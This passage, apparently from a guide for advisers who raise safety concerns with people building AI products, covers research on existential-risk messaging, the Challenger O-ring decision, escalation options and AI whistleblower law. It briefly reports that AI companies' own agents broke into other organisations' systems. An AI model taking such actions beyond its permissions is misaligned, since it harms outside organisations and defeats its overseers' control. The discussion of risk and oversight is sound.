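Some critics also object that talk of extinction distracts people from harm that AI is already doing. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop discussing AI doomsday when AI poses risks today, and said that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

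Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of catastrophe make people less concerned about present harms. Their 10,800 participants were in the United States and Britain. Some read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and others read about benefits. A control group read nothing. The items about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause one by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms.

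One of the three experiments gave weak evidence that reading about catastrophe distracts people from present harms. Those who read about it rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference just missed statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons. The third experiment, with 4,800 people, found no such drop. Whatever they read, people still thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

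These people read a few headlines and then answered questions, but they didn't have to divide up a budget. The founder can worry about the cards and human extinction at the same time, but she has only one developer, and he can't spend the same two days on both. Earlier experiments on carbon policy found that offering a cheap measure reduced support for an expensive one, so measures may compete even if worrying about one risk doesn't reduce worry about another. If the adviser brings up extinction on Thursday, he should be clear that he isn't asking her to spend those two days on it.

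### How blunt to be

The adviser should match his claims to his confidence, and press harder the less time is left and the harder the harm would be to reverse. If he is 30 per cent sure of the danger, he should say 30 per cent whether the launch is six weeks or six minutes away. But if it is six minutes away and the harm can't be undone, he should ask the founder or engineer to stop the launch, and explain afterwards.

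| | The harm can be undone | The harm can't be undone |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks left | Ask a question and suggest a test. | Name the worst outcome and its probability now, and ask for the test before the release. |
| Hours left | State the concern once, and ask her to watch for it and be ready to switch back. | Ask her to stop, even at modest confidence, and say how unsure he is. |

Nobody can undo extinction, so an adviser who thinks a system might lead to it should say so while there is still time to check. If he waits until the last meeting, the warning will sound like a tactic. He can say it calmly and give a low probability if that's what he believes. How hard he presses depends on whether the builder is about to do something that affects the risk, and the founder who handles vegetable orders mostly isn't.

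Her own danger could move down the table quickly. Suppose she separates the cards, but at six the evening before the launch the adviser sees signs in a log that a late change has joined them up again. He should ring her rather than email to say that the log looks a bit odd. He should tell her, "Please don't launch in the morning. I think the agents can read each other's cards again. I'm about 60 per cent sure, and your developer can check in an hour."

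## What to do when the builder says no

The adviser's next move depends on how the founder refuses. She might hear him out and launch anyway, or she might tell him he has a good point and then do nothing about it.

### Three ways of refusing

Suppose she refuses, saying that the bank will refund any charge a restaurant disputes, so the loss would be far smaller than £3 million. The adviser should find out whether that's true and who pays for the refunds. If she's right, he has overestimated the danger and should say so. If she's wrong, he can show her, and he already knows that this fact matters to her. Sometimes they'll agree on the facts and she'll still be willing to take the risk. Then he should ask whose risk it is, because most of the £3 million belongs to customers who haven't heard about the shared cards.

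A polite yes that leads to no action is harder to recognise as a refusal, because it feels like success. "Great point, we'll get to it" commits nobody to anything. The person raising the risk can ask the builder who will do the work, by when, and what that person will put off to make time for it. If the builder can't answer, the person raising the risk should treat the yes as a no.

Or she may refuse to discuss it. If she says "I don't want to hear about the cards again," he still doesn't know whether she has looked into the danger. He should find out whether she objects to him, to the timing or to the subject. If she's tired of him, she may listen to a payments specialist. If nobody at the company may raise the subject, that's worse than a reasoned refusal, because an engineer who finds new evidence next month will have nowhere to take it.

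### Agreement is only part of the way

Psychologists have measured how far a change of intention carries over into behaviour. Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, combined 47 experiments that strengthened some people's intention to do something and then recorded what they did. On average the experiments raised intentions by 0.66 standard deviations and changed behaviour by only 0.36. If you picked one person from the treated group and one from the comparison group, the treated person would have the stronger intention about 68 per cent of the time, but would have done more about 60 per cent of the time. (With no effect, both figures would be 50.)

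Surveys make the link between intention and behaviour look stronger. McDermott (2016) cites an average correlation of 0.53, which accounts for 28 per cent of the variation in behaviour. But people who already jog also intend to jog, and as Sheeran and Webb point out in *The Intention-Behavior Gap*, a correlation like this doesn't show how much changing an intention will change behaviour. In a later meta-analysis of exercise experiments, Ryan Rhodes and Lindsay Dickau found an even weaker effect on behaviour than Webb and Sheeran had.

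Much of this research is about health, where people have to change their own habits. A founder can tell her developer to do the work, which may narrow the gap, but she is also trying to launch a product in November. The adviser should judge Thursday's conversation by whether anyone runs the test on the declined card, sets a limit or moves a date in the following week. If none of this happens, he has changed very little, even if she was charming.

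### The task force that couldn't get its work done

Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, got a yes of this kind in 1985. The company built the boosters in segments and sealed each joint with two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup. If hot gas got past both, the shuttle could be lost. That January, a shuttle flew with its O-rings at 53°F (12°C), the coldest of any flight so far, and gas got past the primary ring in two joints.

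According to the Rogers Commission, which investigated the Challenger accident, Thiokol then tested how well the rubber ring sprang back when a joint opened. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it still hadn't regained contact when the engineers stopped the test after ten minutes.

On 31 July Roger Boisjoly, who worked on the seals, wrote a memo to Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering. He warned of "a catastrophe of the highest order" and asked for a team to solve the problem. The memo persuaded Lund, who announced a team three weeks later.

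By October Boisjoly was complaining that managers weren't supporting the team. His colleague Robert Ebeling opened a report with the word "HELP!" and wrote that people were delaying the work "by every possible means". By December the team had run one hot-gas test, which suggested that the test chamber needed redesigning. That month NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the booster contract, wanted old problems closed, so Thiokol asked it to close the O-ring problem while engineers were still looking for a fix. Brian Russell, who wrote the request, told the Commission that he did it because he was asked to.

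Ebeling had come to think that Thiokol should stop shipping motors. When the Commission asked whether he had told anyone, he answered, "Unfortunately, not to the right people."

In July Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, had even formally declared the seal damage a "launch constraint", which a project has to resolve or explain before each flight. He then waived it for every flight that followed. An if-then commitment is weak if the person who wants to launch can also waive it. Each safe landing made scorched seals look more ordinary. The sociologist Diane Vaughan later called this kind of drift the "normalization of deviance", a term The Public's Radio revisits in *40 years after Challenger lingering guilt and lessons learned*.

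### The night before the launch

On 27 January 1986, forecasters expected 26 to 29°F (about −3 to −2°C) for Challenger's launch the next morning. That evening Thiokol's engineers in Utah held a conference call with NASA managers in Alabama and Florida, and faxed them 13 charts. Boisjoly presented the bench tests and the history of leaks. He compared sealing a gap with cold rubber to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. Lund then gave the company's advice not to launch with the O-rings below 53°F, the lowest temperature it had experience with. Joseph Kilminster, who ran the booster programme at Thiokol, said he couldn't recommend a launch either.

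The Presidential Commission took testimony on how that advice changed within about two hours. Somebody on the call pointed out that a shuttle launched at 75°F had leaked too. Boisjoly replied that the leak at 53°F was far worse. He couldn't quantify his concern when asked, and said he had been trying to get the data since October. George Hardy of Marshall said he was appalled by the recommendation but wouldn't launch against it. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and that under it NASA might have to wait until April.

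Thiokol asked for five minutes off the line and took thirty. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, made their case again with sketches and photographs until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager there, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then made the decision. Boisjoly testified that no engineer had spoken in favour of launching. Kilminster went back on the line and recommended a launch, and when NASA's Stanley Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, nobody answered. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off and all seven astronauts died.

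Lund later explained why he changed his mind. Thiokol had always had to prove to Marshall that it was ready to fly. That evening, he said, he and his colleagues ended up trying to prove that the motor wouldn't work, and they couldn't. He didn't notice the reversal until days later.

Nobody could have met that standard. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that five of the seals held even on the day of the disaster, so a proof that they would all fail would have been wrong. Even when the danger is real, there may be no proof that a system will fail. An adviser who is asked for such proof should ask the builder for evidence that the system is safe in the conditions it's about to meet.

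### Would a better chart have stopped it?

The managers had looked at temperature only for the flights with damaged O-rings. Those flights ranged from 53 to 75°F and showed no obvious pattern. The pattern appears when you add the flights without damage. Of twenty flights at 66°F or above, three had damage. Of four flights at 63°F or below, all four did. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include the four coldest is:

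C(7,4) / C(24,4) = 35 / 10,626

That is about one in 300. The Commission chose its dividing line after seeing the results, which exaggerates the contrast a little. The figure is still a much stronger argument than "away from goodness", the phrase Boisjoly used when asked for a number.

Edward Tufte, who writes about the display of data, argued that one graph of damage against temperature would have saved the astronauts. Robison, Boisjoly, Hoeker and Young (2002) replied that the engineers didn't have temperatures for all the earlier flights, though they had tried to get them. They also objected that Tufte's graph mixed air temperatures with O-ring temperatures and plotted the wrong kind of damage. The point about the missing data is fair, although Boisjoly was defending his own reputation. It also suggests that the best time to improve the argument was the previous autumn, when somebody could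 have collected the temperatures.

Better arguments on the night might have helped the engineers resist the demand for proof. One of them, Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, tried telling Mulloy and Reinartz that he understood the motor was qualified only down to 40°F, so NASA shouldn't accept a recommendation to fly below that. He added that he wouldn't want to explain the launch to a board of inquiry. They told him it wasn't his concern.

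The engineers were also talking to the wrong people. A call to Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme, would probably have done more good than adding a fourteenth chart to their presentation. Judson Lovingood, Reinartz's deputy at Marshall, had suggested early in the evening that Reinartz alert Aldrich, but Reinartz decided not to. Aldrich, his superior Jesse Moore, the launch director and the head of the Kennedy Space Center all testified that they hadn't known of Thiokol's objections. The launch director said he wouldn't have launched if he had known. He would have found it hard to say anything else after seven deaths, but the Commission also thought a launch highly unlikely if the decision-makers had known all the facts.

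### Further steps, roughly in order of cost

An adviser who has heard a no can still do several things, most of which will strain his relationship with the builder.

| Step | What it can add | What it can cost |
|---|---|---|
| Write it down | Turns a vague answer into a decision with a name on it | Little, if the note is short and fair |
| Ask another decision-maker | Brings in somebody with authority and less attachment to the date | The builder may think he went behind her back |
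| Go to the board or investors | Reaches people who can overrule her | Her trust, and perhaps her position |
| Act with colleagues | Makes the concern harder to dismiss as one person's hobby | The builder faces a faction, and everyone in it takes a risk |
| Go to a regulator | May force her to produce documents or stop | He can't call off an investigation |
| Go public | Brings in customers, reporters and lawmakers | Most of his access, and possibly his career |
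| Resign | Frees him to speak and shows that he means it | His influence inside, and perhaps his post goes to someone less worried |

The steps for escalating a concern don't have a fixed order. A quiet resignation, for example, may do less damage to a friendship than a letter to the investors. The person raising the concern can also skip steps when the harm is imminent and irreversible, as crew members can when using graded assertiveness in a cockpit.

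A written note should give the builder's reasons as fairly as the adviser's own, and the adviser should invite the builder to correct it. Boisjoly's memos helped the Commission establish who had known what, but they didn't stop the launch. An adviser who writes mainly to avoid blame later has begun to give up on preventing the harm.

Someone who plans to go over the builder's head should normally tell her first. She may change her mind, and she will at least hear it from him. He shouldn't threaten to go to the board to win an argument about something he wouldn't really take there.

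Engineers can suffer for speaking up even after a disaster has proved them right. In the Online Ethics Center's *Post-Disaster Treatment*, Boisjoly recalls that company lawyers advised him and McDonald before a hearing to answer only yes or no. They ignored the advice, and both later said that Thiokol had sidelined them. The company called it a reorganisation, but the Los Angeles Times editorial *Punishing the Whistle-Blowers* reported that McDonald had gone from running the booster project to sharing a staff, and that Rogers believed the company had punished the two men. McDonald later led the redesign of the joint.

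### What employees' letters and resignations changed

When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it. This put nearly $2 million of his vested shares at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). The company backed down after reporters covered the agreements.

That June he and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws offered little protection because many of the risks they feared weren't yet illegal. They asked companies to drop such agreements, set up an anonymous way to reach the board and regulators, and not retaliate against people who went public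 after other channels had failed.

Kokotajlo's refusal and the press had made OpenAI retreat on the shares before the letter. The letter's clearest effect may have been on legislation. California's law and the main bill in Congress both protect some warnings about dangers that aren't illegal, a protection the thirteen had said was missing. But lawmakers had other reasons to act, and there is no sign that the letter delayed a model.

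More than 1,100 employees had signed another letter, "Pacing the Frontier", when it launched in July 2026, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. A company would find it hard to punish a thousand people for signing a letter it has endorsed. But a company can also endorse a letter without intending to act on it. By the end of September, both companies had promised to take in embedded evaluators and had paused some training or testing. It's hard to say how much the letter contributed, because over the same months their own agents had broken into other organisations' systems, which would have worried the companies even without the letter.

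Resignations have a similarly mixed record. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on controlling superhuman AI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". His words got wide attention, but OpenAI dissolved the team that month, and its staff lost whatever protection a senior leader could give them. Kokotajlo may have gained influence by leaving, since he went on to lead *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about how AI might get out of control. Resigning seems most useful when someone has something to say that he couldn't say while employed there, and least useful when his main value was his influence on decisions inside the company.

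### What the law protects

In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. As Sayidali and colleagues observe, almost nobody could prove that such a firing was retaliation, and other employees will decide for themselves whether it was.

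California has the most specific whistleblower protection in force. Its frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and covers companies that train the largest models. It protects employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. They may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company who has authority over them or the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the law's own rules or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic" risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The protection doesn't cover reports to journalists. The biggest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who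 uses it.

The European Union protects more people, but only if they report a breach of the law. Since August 2026 its AI Act has applied the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to anyone who learns of a breach of the Act through work and reports it, including contractors and former staff. They can report inside the company or to an authority. They can also go public if the authority doesn't act in time, normally three months, or if they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger to the public. If the employer then punishes them, it has to prove it had another reason. The Act requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, so a company that ignored one might be in breach.

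No American federal law was written specifically to protect AI employees who warn about risks. The federal statute that covers warnings about a "substantial and specific" danger protects only government workers, and employees of private companies are mostly protected only when they report particular kinds of lawbreaking. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of an OpenAI employee who had foreseen the attack on Hugging Face and told the government. It's unclear whether the law would have protected that employee.

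Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would extend that standard to the AI industry. He introduced it in May 2025, and in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reported in early November that the Act was still pending, after Grassley had tried to fast-track it in late September. An employee considering speaking out should see a lawyer before copying any documents, since a court may treat copying them differently from giving the warning.

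### Do loud critics help quiet ones?

An adviser who keeps talking to builders may worry that colleagues who go public will undermine his work. A movement's extreme wing can help or harm its moderates, an influence sociologists call the radical flank effect.

In 2022 Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg reported two online experiments on the animal rights and climate movements, with 2,772 participants. People supported a moderate group more when the movement also had a faction that used radical tactics, because the moderates looked more reasonable by comparison. Radical tactics such as damaging property had this effect, but a radical agenda didn't. A British survey suggests a similar effect. After Just Stop Oil blocked the M25 motorway in November 2022, Markus Ostarek and colleagues found that people who had become more aware of the group also became more supportive of Friends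 of the Earth. Overall support for Friends of the Earth rose only slightly, from about 50 to 53 per cent.

These results are less encouraging for AI than they first look. People who call for a halt to AI mostly have a radical agenda but use ordinary tactics such as letters, books and interviews, and the experiments found no benefit from a radical agenda alone. The participants were also members of the public with no product to defend. A builder may group together everyone who worries about AI, as Topaz did after reading about armies of evil drones. The evidence gives a moderate adviser little reason to silence louder critics or to count on their help.

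The more practical objection is that going public usually ends the adviser's access and may make other builders warier of inviting advisers in. He has to compare what he could achieve with that access against what he could achieve by speaking out. Suppose that by keeping quiet he has a 10 per cent chance each year, for five years, of winning a safety measure, which is worth half a measure in expectation. Suppose going public has a 30 per cent chance of fixing the present danger. If all the dangers are about equally bad, speaking out is worth 0.3 of a measure, and he should keep his access. If the present danger is ten times worse than the others, speaking out is worth the equivalent of three measures, and he should speak.

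Keeping access to the builder can also become an excuse for staying quiet, because there's always a later meeting that might matter more. The person raising the risk can guard against this by deciding early what would be worth losing access over, and telling a friend.

### If the founder refuses

Suppose the founder agrees to separate the cards but insists on launching to all six hundred customers. She has heard his reasons and given hers, and the launch is her decision. He should send her a short email: "The cards will be separate by Friday week. I'd still start with fifty customers because of the credit agreements, and you'd rather not because of November. Could we look at the log together in the first week?" He shouldn't raise the launch again until then unless he learns something new.

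It's different if she knows every agent can read every card and decides to launch anyway without telling her customers. The adviser might first ask her to check the arrangement with her payment company. The card industry's security rules require businesses to limit access to card data to those who need it, and she may care about those rules even if she thinks his fears about agents are silly. If she won't ask, he can tell her he intends to raise it with her investors, and then do so. The developer may agree with the adviser but could lose his job, so the adviser shouldn't press him to sign anything.

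The new AI laws won't help much here because she doesn't train frontier models and the adviser doesn't work for her. The payment company is the nearest thing she has to a regulator, and it could cut off her payments. He should go to it only if the investors do nothing and the launch is close, and he should expect to lose a friend. A public post naming her company would be harder to justify as long as a private warning might still protect the customers.

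He has no job to resign from. But if she wants to tell people that an engineer they respect has looked over the agent, he can refuse to let her use his name.
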